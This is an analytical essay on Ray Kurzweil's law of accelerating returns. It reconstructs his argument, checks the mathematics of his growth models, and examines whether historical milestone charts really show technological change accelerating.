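# Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns and the Speed of AI Progress

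## What Kurzweil claimed, step by step

The law of accelerating returns is the claim by the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage produces better means of making the next. He considers technology an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution. He calls the claim a law, but it is a generalisation from historical data and an explanation of why the pattern should last.

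Kurzweil also bases his AI forecasts on the law of accelerating returns. He argues that cheaper computing will bring machines up to human ability, and that the machines will then take over research, including the design of their successors, and speed up research of every kind. Whether work that now takes decades could be done in months depends on how much of this argument is right.

### From an inventor's problem to a law

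Kurzweil, the principal developer of the first software that could read print in any ordinary typeface, came to the subject through a practical worry about timing. In *The Power of Ideas* (2005), the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time. The device works, but the parts and markets it needs do not exist yet. He therefore began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications improved. In his Edge talk *The Singularity*, he says he also modelled the pace of paradigm shifts. By the 1980s he was using the models to make long-range forecasts, and in the 1990s he gathered data on information technologies and worked out the law.

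*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced the law to general readers. Edward Rothstein, discussing the book in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found the argument of its first part more startling than its predictions about machines. As he understood it, the speed of change depends only on the relation between order and chaos, not on any particular material or invention. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a 2004 restatement, Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, which for a living thing is survival. For example, a simple theory that replaces two complicated ones has more order and less complexity. Chaos is the surrounding disorder, from which evolution draws its variations.

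Kurzweil had already set out the claim in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added charts of memory, genome sequencing and Internet traffic. In it, Kurzweil conceded that order is hard to measure because each case needs its own test of success, and he suggested economic success as the test for technology. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) returned to the subject. In both books he predicts the Singularity, his name for a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. He dates it to about 2045 and expects human-level AI by 2029.

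### Six epochs and the feedback between them

*The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, places the law inside a history of the universe. Each epoch has its own way of holding information:

1. Physics and chemistry: the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: DNA.
3. Brains: patterns of nerve connections.
4. Technology: the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
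6. The spread of that intelligence through the matter of the universe.

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that humanity was still in the fourth.

He calls the link between epochs "indirection." Evolution creates a capability, then uses it to create the next one. DNA gave life a durable record of designs that had worked. Evolution guided by DNA produced animals with brains, and one species with abstract thought and suitable thumbs began to make tools. The same process happens on a smaller scale within a single industry. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, according to Kurzweil, they used computers that worked out many details of the next generation's design.

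Kurzweil describes a further feedback, through spending, to explain why the rate of improvement should itself rise. As computing gets cheaper for the same performance, more people buy it, and the industry has more to spend on improving it. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 its yearly revenue exceeded a trillion dollars.

Kurzweil's argument for the law doesn't need all six epochs. Nothing in the first epoch copies itself, so selection has no variations to keep, and the sixth is speculation about the far future. The argument rests on the period from DNA to computers, and even there some of the comparisons are loose. Kurzweil compares the growth of mammal brains, about one cubic inch every hundred thousand years, with the doubling of computer capacity every year. Brain size grows by a fixed amount while computer capacity multiplies, and he acknowledges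 that neither is a measure of intelligence by itself.

### The terms of the argument

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over equal periods of time. Kurzweil's favourite illustration is the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board takes about four billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the whole board takes 18 million trillion.

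A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a constant length of time, called its doubling time. Over two years in the 1980s, the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and a decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million over two years. The doubling time was one year in both cases, but the general public noticed only the later growth. Kurzweil often makes the stronger claim that growth is double exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially and the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

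Kurzweil accepts that every specific technical method follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Rabbits in Australia followed the same pattern, multiplying fast until food and space ran short.

Kurzweil argues that growth gets past the ceiling through a paradigm shift, in which a new basic method of solving a problem replaces the old one. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes to get more computing for the money, until they could not make the tubes any smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. Transistors were already selling in portable radios by then, and they later replaced tubes in computers. A new S-curve began as the old one flattened. A long enough series of these curves, each steeper and higher than the one before, produces continuing exponential growth.

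Price-performance is the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil compares the IBM 7094 he used as a student at MIT in 1967 with his own $2,000 computer of 2004. The newer machine was about 8,000 times as fast and cost roughly a thousandth as much, so speed per dollar rose about eight million times before adjusting for inflation, doubling about every nineteen months. Kurzweil adds that counting the larger memory and better software would make the doubling time even shorter.

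### Three lengths of time that are easy to confuse

"Faster development" can mean any of the following:

- The time from an idea to a working result. Kurzweil's example is the SARS virus, which scientists sequenced 31 days after identifying it, against more than fifteen years for HIV. The HIV figure is wrong, since laboratories published that virus's full sequence in early 1985, about two years after isolating it. The gain is still large.
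- The time from one generation of a product to the next. In 2004 new generations of computer chip came about two years apart.
- The time from the first product to wide use. The telephone needed about half a century to reach significant use, and the cell phone about a decade.

Kurzweil switches between different time intervals without saying so. One short list includes the two years between chips, the century that the printing press took to spread, and a general statement that "paradigm shift times are halving every decade". In the 2005 book, he treats the speed at which people adopt new paradigms as parallel to the speed of technical progress. His chart of historical milestones uses another interval, the time between one great event and the next.

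Development time, the time between releases, and the time until wide use can differ. A cell phone could reach every existing telephone on the day its owner bought it, while the first telephones could reach almost nobody, so faster adoption may reflect older networks and richer buyers more than faster invention. Chip makers can also work on several generations at once and release one every two years, although each takes much longer to develop. Here, "development cycle" means the time from starting work on a new generation of something to having it. It does not include the time until wide use.

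### The argument in six premises

Kurzweil presents the law as a list of principles, some of which restate others. Set out as a chain of reasoning that runs from the past to the effects of AI, the argument needs six premises:

1. Major steps in evolution and technology have come at ever shorter intervals.
2. They did so because each stage found a faster way to try variations and keep the useful ones.
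3. Information technology allows a measurement of the speedup, which survives the exhaustion of any one method.
4. Better tools outrun the growing difficulty of new problems.
5. AI will take over the making of better AI.
6. Faster research shortens development in the world at large.

The first premise is nearly word for word from Kurzweil's 2001 essay. He writes that the first cells took billions of years to emerge, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion (when the main animal body plans appeared) took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

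Kurzweil also claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. To get that figure, he counts the first decade at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth, which gives 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 15,000. Both totals assume that "progress" is one quantity with one rate, and that assumption matters much more than the difference between them.

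The feedback idea in the second premise is Kurzweil's, but the wording about variations is a reconstruction. It combines his claims that DNA made evolutionary experiments faster and that it kept a protected record of the results. He also cites sexual reproduction, which mixed genes in new combinations, and the body plans of the Cambrian. Once those plans were settled, evolution was free to work on organs such as the brain. For humans, he cites better ways of recording information. This wording describes a mechanism that biologists and historians can check, whereas "each stage builds on the last" would fit almost any history.

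The third premise is also Kurzweil's own, and it is the one for which he has the most data. Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, later chairman of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that price-performance had been growing exponentially long before chips existed. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The four past transitions are encouraging, but they are a small number from which to infer that a replacement will always be ready in time.

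Kurzweil relies on the fourth premise without quite stating it. If the tools improve tenfold while the remaining problems become ten times harder, progress continues at the same speed, however strong the feedback. He does allow for problems getting harder within a single method, which is why each method levels off in his account. But neither his list of principles nor the equations in the 2001 essay include problems getting harder from one method to the next.

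The closest he comes is a complaint about what he calls "scientist's pessimism". He argues in *The Six Epochs* that researchers absorbed in today's obstacles forget the more powerful tools they will soon have. His example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and it seemed natural to estimate that the rest would take a century. The project took less than the planned fifteen years. Better tools greatly sped up this task, but its difficulty stayed fixed because the genome's length did not change. The example is weaker evidence about fields in which the easy discoveries come first.

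Kurzweil states the fifth premise explicitly and credits older writers with the idea. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil uses the idea to answer critics who objected that acceleration must stop once change becomes too fast for people to follow. He replies that people will no longer set the pace by then. He asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. He suggests that they would first find ways to become even more intelligent. In the 2024 book, he expects self-improving AI in the 2030s.

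The sixth premise is partly Kurzweil's own. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from the 2024 book, makes the claim for medicine. He predicts that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some of the key evidence on a drug's safety and effectiveness in hours, rather than the years that clinical trials typically take. He foresees legitimate worry about dangers that a simulation might miss, as well as political and bureaucratic resistance, but expects the technology to prevail in the end.

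Others make similar promises about different parts of the process. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, says he hopes to cut drug discovery to months. Discovery ends with a promising substance, which must still go through trials in people.

Extending the premise from medicine to the world at large is a reconstruction of Kurzweil's argument, though it has support in his 2005 book. He writes there that "information technology" will come to include the full range of economic activity. If that is right, whatever holds for computing will one day hold for factories and hospitals too. But physical processes, such as waiting for concrete to set, can still delay a factory that runs on software.

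### How the claim narrowed

In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and he saw information technology as only the area where it could be measured best. He also held that the growth rates were themselves growing exponentially. By his account, computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

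Kurzweil plotted 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line on this scale, but his line curved upwards, which meant that the doubling time was getting shorter.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil kept the law's full scope but gave two speeds. He claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts in general doubled every decade, while the power of information technologies doubled about every year. In the opening summary, he said that information technologies in particular had the second level of exponential growth, and gave rising research budgets as the reason.

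By 2024 Kurzweil had made the definition much narrower. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, he describes the law as the tendency of information technologies such as computing to become exponentially cheaper, because each advance makes the next easier to design. The chart beside it runs from 1939 to 2023 and shows, in his words, "a roughly straight line". He puts the current doubling time at about sixteen months. He calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out, which agrees with that doubling time. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given about 260,000 times as much.

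Kurzweil has not withdrawn the larger story. The first chapter of his 2024 book retells the six epochs, and he still writes that progress is accelerating. But a straight line on that kind of chart means steady exponential growth, without the rising growth rate he reported in 2001. This smaller claim is easier to test and much easier to defend. It also supports fewer conclusions, because the price of computing can fall steadily for decades while the time needed to test a drug or build a power station stays the same.

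## The mathematics of accelerating growth

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil also wrote the law of accelerating returns as a set of equations. They specify how quickly growth speeds up, which his verbal argument leaves open. Feedback between tools and knowledge can produce either growth with a constant doubling time or growth that would reach infinity on a particular date. The difference affects any forecast of how fast development cycles will shrink.

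### Feedback and exponential growth

The model has two main quantities. V is price-performance. W is "world knowledge", which here means knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil connects them with two assumptions:

- Price-performance is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to price-performance: dW/dt = c₂V.

The expression dW/dt means the amount by which W grows per year at a given moment, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

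dW/dt = c₁c₂W

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by c₁c₂, so it stays the same however large W becomes. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, knowledge and price-performance both double about every two years.

An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly takes off. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote of a "knee of the curve", after which a trend turns explosive. The writer Kevin Kelly challenged this kind of language. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but still held that its effects become explosive once the quantity is large enough to transform the world.

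Exponential growth does not prove feedback, however. The roboticist Hans Moravec's earlier paper, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), uses the same two letters, V for computing power and W for knowledge. It begins by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially. This produces Moore's law without computers helping to design computers, so a straight line on Kurzweil's logarithmic chart fits growth with or without feedback equally well.

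### Adding growth in spending

Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines curved upwards, so he needed a growth rate that rises. He added a third quantity, N, for spending on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, which gives:

dW/dt = a·e^(bt)·W

Here a is the growth rate of knowledge at the start, and b is the growth rate of spending. Dividing both sides by W leaves the percentage growth rate of knowledge on the left and a·e^(bt) on the right. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially. Adding up the growth from the start to time t gives the solution:

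W = W₀·exp[(a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

The notation exp[x] means e raised to the power x. This is double exponential growth, because there is an exponential inside the exponent.

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, which has the form (C^(pt))^(qt) with the constants renamed. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, but it simplifies to C^(pqt²) because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. The solution would be correct if spending grew linearly from zero.

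In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) repeats the mistake of calling the time-squared formula a double exponential. Kurzweil had already published a true double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), without mentioning the earlier version.

The error did not affect the curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data, which appears in both places:

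S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11]

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and Y is the year. The formula is a true double exponential. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to two years in the late 1950s and 1.2 years in 2000, close to the figures Kurzweil gives in words. The choice of formula matters most for long forecasts. A time-squared curve that matches Kurzweil's fitted curve in 1900 and 2000, and starts with the same growth rate, reaches about 10³⁸ calculations per second by 2100, while his reaches about 10⁵⁸. Only data from later machines can show whether either curve holds that far.

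The equations are also inconsistent with the fitted curve, given how much spending on computing grew. The equations make the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending, but in the fitted curve that rate rises by only 1.2% a year. Spending should therefore have roughly doubled between the mid-1940s and 2005. It actually went from a handful of projects to about a trillion dollars a year. Under the equations, even a thousandfold rise in spending would have cut the doubling time from about two years to less than a day.

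Extra money evidently produced much less acceleration than the model allows. Each additional researcher may have added less than the last, or the remaining improvements may have been harder to find, and the equations have no term for either effect.

### How much existing knowledge helps

A more general equation makes room for problems that get harder:

dW/dt = c·W^φ

The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) describes how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the production of more. If φ is 0, existing knowledge makes no difference and knowledge grows in a straight line. If φ is 1, the equation is Kurzweil's first model. Economists try to estimate φ from records of research.

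When φ is not 1, the solution is:

W^(1−φ) = W₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)ct

When φ is below 1, knowledge W eventually grows as a power of time, roughly as time squared if φ is one half. When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and W reaches infinity at a finite date, W₀^(1−φ)/[c(φ − 1)] years after the start.

The difference is easier to see in the doubling times. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. The table compares four cases in which the first doubling takes ten years. In the double exponential case, the growth rate itself doubles every decade, which is much faster than in Kurzweil's fitted curve.

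| Growth | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (φ = ½) | 10, 14.1, 20, 28.3 | 748 years | Never |
| Exponential (φ = 1) | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 years | Never |
| Double exponential | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 | 35 years | Never |
| Hyperbolic (φ = 2) | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Just under 20 years | After 20 years |

Double exponential and hyperbolic growth look alike at first because doubling times get shorter in both. But the hyperbolic doubling times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, while the sum of the double exponential doubling times grows without limit.

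World population is the best-known historical example of a hyperbolic fit. One explanation, from the economist Michael Kremer, is that more people produce more inventions, which in turn support more people. Sandberg notes that several researchers found a good fit to past population figures, but that population has departed from the curve since about 1970. A hyperbolic curve can therefore fit a long stretch of history and still fail well before the date at which it predicts an infinite value.

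### Whether Kurzweil's model can avoid infinity

Kurzweil's model keeps φ at 1 and gets its extra acceleration from spending. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he acknowledges that any φ above 1 produces an infinity, but he denies that any quantity will literally become infinite, because matter and energy appear to be finite. In his reply to Kelly, he explains that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that outside observers cannot see past. The density there is large but not infinite.

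Sandberg questions how the model handles spending. In the equations, N grows with time, regardless of knowledge (W). But if knowledge makes the economy or the population larger, and these pay for computing, N should depend on W. Kurzweil's verbal account is consistent with this point, since he says that the industry spends more because computing has become more cost-effective.

If spending were proportional to knowledge, the equation would become dW/dt = cW², which is hyperbolic. Growth would still be hyperbolic if spending rose only as the tenth root of knowledge (φ = 1.1). Each doubling would then take 93% as long as the last, and knowledge would become infinite after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling.

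This doesn't show that real growth is hyperbolic. If problems get harder as knowledge accumulates, the base value of φ, before any feedback from spending, could be well below 1, and the extra spending might only keep growth exponential. But Kurzweil's description of the feedback implies faster growth than his equations do, and he avoids the infinity only by making spending independent of knowledge.

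Kurzweil offers a second derivation of the double exponential that does not use spending. He assumes that knowledge has a network effect. When the Internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to each user rises, but by less than double. He takes the value to each user as proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, which leads to:

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

The solution is W = exp(e^t − 1) if W starts at 1. The appendix omits the −1, which doesn't change the type of growth, but a slightly stronger network effect would. Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm makes W infinite in finite time, as does raising it to any power above 1. The evidence for a power of exactly 1 is thin. It consists of an estimate of how users value a network and a double exponential curve that Kurzweil had already fitted to computing.

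Moravec found the same sensitivity. He tried V = e^W but judged it too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He then weakened the assumption step by step. With computers producing the knowledge, V = W gave exponential growth, but V = W² still gave an infinity, which he had not expected in that range.

An infinity in an equation is a poor reason to reject it altogether. Sandberg points out that theories of gravity also contain infinities, which mark where those theories stop applying. A hyperbolic equation could describe the next few decades correctly and fail afterwards. Kurzweil's curves stay finite, but they must also stop applying at some point. In *Appendix L*, Bess compares exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which ends when the fuel runs out or the explosion scatters it.

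None of the equations so far contains a ceiling. Sandberg's review includes one that does:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Here X is knowledge, K is the most that anyone could ever know, and r is a constant. Growth is nearly exponential while X is small and slows as X approaches K, which produces an S-curve. Physical resources set another limit. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume of space that grows only as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set limits, but in his models growth does not approach them this century.

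### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known numbers come from a simpler calculation. If the rate of progress starts at one year of progress per year and doubles every decade, the total after T years is:

14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1)

The 14.4 is ten divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Over a century, the formula gives about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate. Kurzweil gets 20,000 by using a shortcut, counting each decade at its final rate. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of a 2005 talk, gives a figure that fits the same shortcut: 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years. The shortcut gives 10,220 for that period, while smooth growth gives about 7,400.

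The shortcut also explains Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the first contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40, for a total of 100. With smooth growth, 25 years produce about 67 years of progress, and a full century of progress takes about 30 years.

If growth is smooth, the twentieth century's progress equals 14.4 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil's estimate was 25 years in his Edge talk and about 20 in the 2005 book. His comparison between centuries is more reliable. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so under either method the twenty-first century would see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

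In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also predicted another twenty years' worth of progress by 2014, and the same again in the following seven years. If the intervals kept halving, from fourteen years to seven to three and a half, growth would be hyperbolic: the intervals would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubled every decade, the first four intervals would be 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, shrinking more and more slowly.

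All these figures are based on a rate of progress that grows exponentially, doubling every ten years. They leave out Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration is itself speeding up. Their pace is also very different from that of his computing curve, in which the percentage growth rate takes about 57 years to double. The two paces don't contradict each other, because progress and price-performance are different quantities, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

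### From twenty years to two months

The same arithmetic applies to development cycles. If they halved every decade, as Kurzweil says paradigm shift times do, a cycle that starts at length L₀ would shrink after t years to:

L = L₀ × 2^(−t/10)

Shortening a cycle from 20 years to two months reduces it by a factor of 120, which takes 6.9 halvings. At one halving per decade, that is about 69 years, so a 20-year cycle in 2001 would shrink to two months in about 2070.

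If the claim holds, a development cycle that took five years in 2001 would take about 11 months in 2026, and one that took ten years would take 21 months. Kurzweil applied the same rule to adoption in his 2005 book. He estimated that a technology took about a decade to go from an expensive first version to cheap, widespread use, and expected this lag to fall to two or three years within twenty years.

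Even if the halvings sped up at the pace of Kurzweil's computing curve, cycle times would still take about 50 years to fall from 20 years to two months. To fall that far within ten years, they would have to halve every 17 months. To do so between 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI, and 2045, when he expects the Singularity, they would have to halve every 28 months. The past trend he reports is far too slow for this, so a fall from decades to months within a decade or two needs a further mechanism, and Kurzweil proposes AI that takes over the research.

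A mechanism of that kind would operate cycle by cycle, with each generation of tools shortening the work on the next. If the first cycle takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the cycles last 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and so on. After about 40 years, the next cycle takes less than two months. This is hyperbolic growth again, since infinitely many cycles would fit into 40 years. But if each cycle is only 10% shorter than the last, reaching a cycle of less than two months takes about 198 years, nearly three times as long as it would if cycle length halved every decade.

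## Whether history's milestones show acceleration

Kurzweil's first premise is that major steps have come at ever shorter intervals. His main evidence is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in his 2005 book. Each point is a milestone, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, writing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic.

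The first complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. On a chart, the points in between lie near a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

Kurzweil chose these milestones himself. To show that his choice made no difference, he added a second chart in *The Six Epochs* that combines fifteen lists. They include timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and a calendar by the astronomer Carl Sagan that fits the history of the universe into one year. A third chart, which slopes the same way as the other two, shows 28 "canonical milestones" from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant. Modis describes how he derived them in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002).

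### Why a list of milestones tends to slope downward

Imagine a town where one notable event has happened every ten years for 1,280 years. Change in the town has never sped up. On a chart like Kurzweil's, a complete record would produce a flat line, because the next event always came ten years later. But a chronicler who has room for only eight events, and who knows more about recent times, might keep the ones in this table:

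| Event kept (years ago) | Years to the next event kept | Years to the next event that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 640 | 10 |
| 640 | 320 | 10 |
| 320 | 160 | 10 |
| 160 | 80 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | – | – |

The events the chronicler kept form a perfectly straight downward line. They include both events from the last 20 years, but only one of the 64 from the earliest 640 years.

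The chart's design adds to the effect. The next milestone must also lie in the past, so the interval after a milestone from 100 years ago cannot be longer than 100 years, and recent milestones have short intervals whatever happened. Ancient milestones could have short intervals only if compilers listed events that happened a few years apart a billion years ago, and nobody can date rocks that precisely.

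Real lists are uneven in the same way. One of Modis's milestones, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion, the spread of plants onto land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. Those events span more than 200 million years. The century before 2000 has three milestones. A compiler who split the distant past as finely as the twentieth century would add many short intervals at the old end of the chart.

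The chart also gives every milestone equal weight. The Internet and the sequencing of the human genome share a single data point, which counts as much as the origin of life. If the older milestones are mostly more important, the intervals may shrink only because compilers include less important events as they approach their own time.

Modis raises this possibility himself in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). An acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and Modis wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He concedes that fading memory alone would explain the pattern in his data.

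Hardly anyone doubts that technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, when people made hand axes of much the same form for more than a million years. But a list with this bias cannot show how much faster, or whether the speedup has been smooth.

### The view from an earlier century

Kurzweil's chart stops at the personal computer, about thirty years before he published the chart. Kevin Drum (2005), in a *Washington Monthly* post on the book, extended the line to the month he was writing and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI but asked why the Singularity was still forty years away if the chart was right.

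Kevin Kelly made the objection more general in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book *The Technium*. He argued that at almost any time in history, the chart would have shown the singularity as near. His example is Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works for any observer in 1800.) Franklin's line would also have run straight down to his own day, as would one drawn when the first cities appeared.

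Kelly overstates this by treating it as a property of all such graphs. If milestones really had been speeding up towards an infinite rate in about 2029, and were arriving roughly once a century in 1800, a complete list compiled in 1800 would have shown the latest intervals levelling off at around a century. The line would have kept falling only if the compiler had added recent events that later lists leave out.

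Someone compiling a list of milestones in 1800 might well have done so. The hot-air balloon (1783), smallpox vaccination (1796) and the electric battery (1800) were all new and astonishing then, but none is among Modis's milestones.

A case from a century before Kurzweil partly supports Kelly. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on the doubling of coal output. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Adams therefore saw history heading for a singularity, using quite different data from Kurzweil's. But his latest date was more than a century away, whereas Kelly's argument would have put the singularity in Adams's own time.

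Kurzweil called Drum's extension of the line "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates, and he said these charts were meant only to show that acceleration had happened. To project the trend, he would plot the intervals against ordinary calendar time, as he had done for the adoption of the telephone, television and other communication technologies.

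He is right about the extension, but his reply means the chart cannot serve as a countdown, despite its name. His reply also doesn't account for the events that compilers forget. The adoption data don't solve these problems either, because they measure how long a technology takes to spread.

### How independent the lists are

Kurzweil answers the charge that he selected events to fit his line by saying that it "does not depend on my particular selection of events", since lists from many compilers produce the same slope. Modis, who supplied the data, is less confident and says that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. Two of the fifteen are his own. The Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer sent him another without dates, and Modis filled in the dates under the influence of the lists he already had. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for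 a class.

The lists have the fewest entries for recent history, the period that matters most for a forecast. Modis found that Sagan's calendar was the only outside source that covered the twentieth century, so he added his own list. He also suspected that Sagan had sometimes picked events to fill slots in the calendar instead of letting the events determine the spacing.

Even compilers who never consult each other use similar textbooks, depend on the same surviving rocks and fossils, and want to know how humans came about. Combining their lists cancels out individual quirks but leaves any bias they share. If fifteen compilers all know more about the last century than about the one before, all fifteen lists will be skewed toward recent events.

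A series of 20 "biospheric revolutions" compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov provides a better test than Kurzweil's fifteen lists, because Panov did not know of Modis's work. Korotayev (2025) compared Panov's series with Modis's in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* and found that they had no sources in common. Most of Panov's sources were Russian. Only one milestone, the origin of life four billion years ago, has practically the same name and date in both series. Although the two series barely match between the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of modern humans, they produce almost the same curve.

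Different sets of events produce the same curve, which Korotayev takes as a sign of a real regularity. But this result also suggests the opposite conclusion, that the curve comes from the way people space out events. If history had a definite set of turning points, independent compilers should mostly have found the same ones.

Many of Panov's revolutions are the boundaries between geological eras, then archaeological periods, then historical ages. Scholars divide time more finely where more evidence survives.

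### Modis's S-curve and its forecasts

Modis began with 302 dates from thirteen lists. He sorted them into time slots that grew longer towards the past, choosing the slots so that each contained one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became a milestone. On average, each milestone lies about 2.2 times as far back as the one that followed it. Because the slots themselves lengthen towards the past, the method favours this kind of spacing.

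He then needed a measure of how much change each milestone brought. He defined importance as the change multiplied by the time until the next milestone:

Importance = change × duration

If all milestones are equally important, the change is proportional to one divided by the interval between milestones, so the measure contains no information beyond the dates. He fitted an exponential curve and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve to this measure, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date.

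The S-curve fitted slightly better and put the peak rate of change at about 1990. But the two curves are almost identical until close to the peak, so the choice between them depends on the last few points. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data can be read as the first half of an S-curve or as the approach to a singularity.

The forecasts, by contrast, are very different. These are the dates in the 2012 paper:

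| Fit | Next five milestones |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| S-curve | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 |

Modis's 2002 paper used the S-curve to predict the next three milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152. He counted from 2000, although his last milestone, the Internet, was in 1995.

The exponential forecast implied a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year, neither of which happened on any reasonable count. Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (2020) that none of the forecast's first three milestones had appeared. He still expected the next milestone in about 2033, and suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

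In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, in 1995. The S-curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential about 13, so the S-curve was closer, though off by ten years. A new fit to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, puts the next one at about 2050.

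The success depends on what counts as a milestone. Including the smartphone (2007) and CRISPR gene editing (2012) would give intervals of 12, 5 and 11 years since 1995, which look much more like continued acceleration. Modis's method has no rule for deciding whether to include them.

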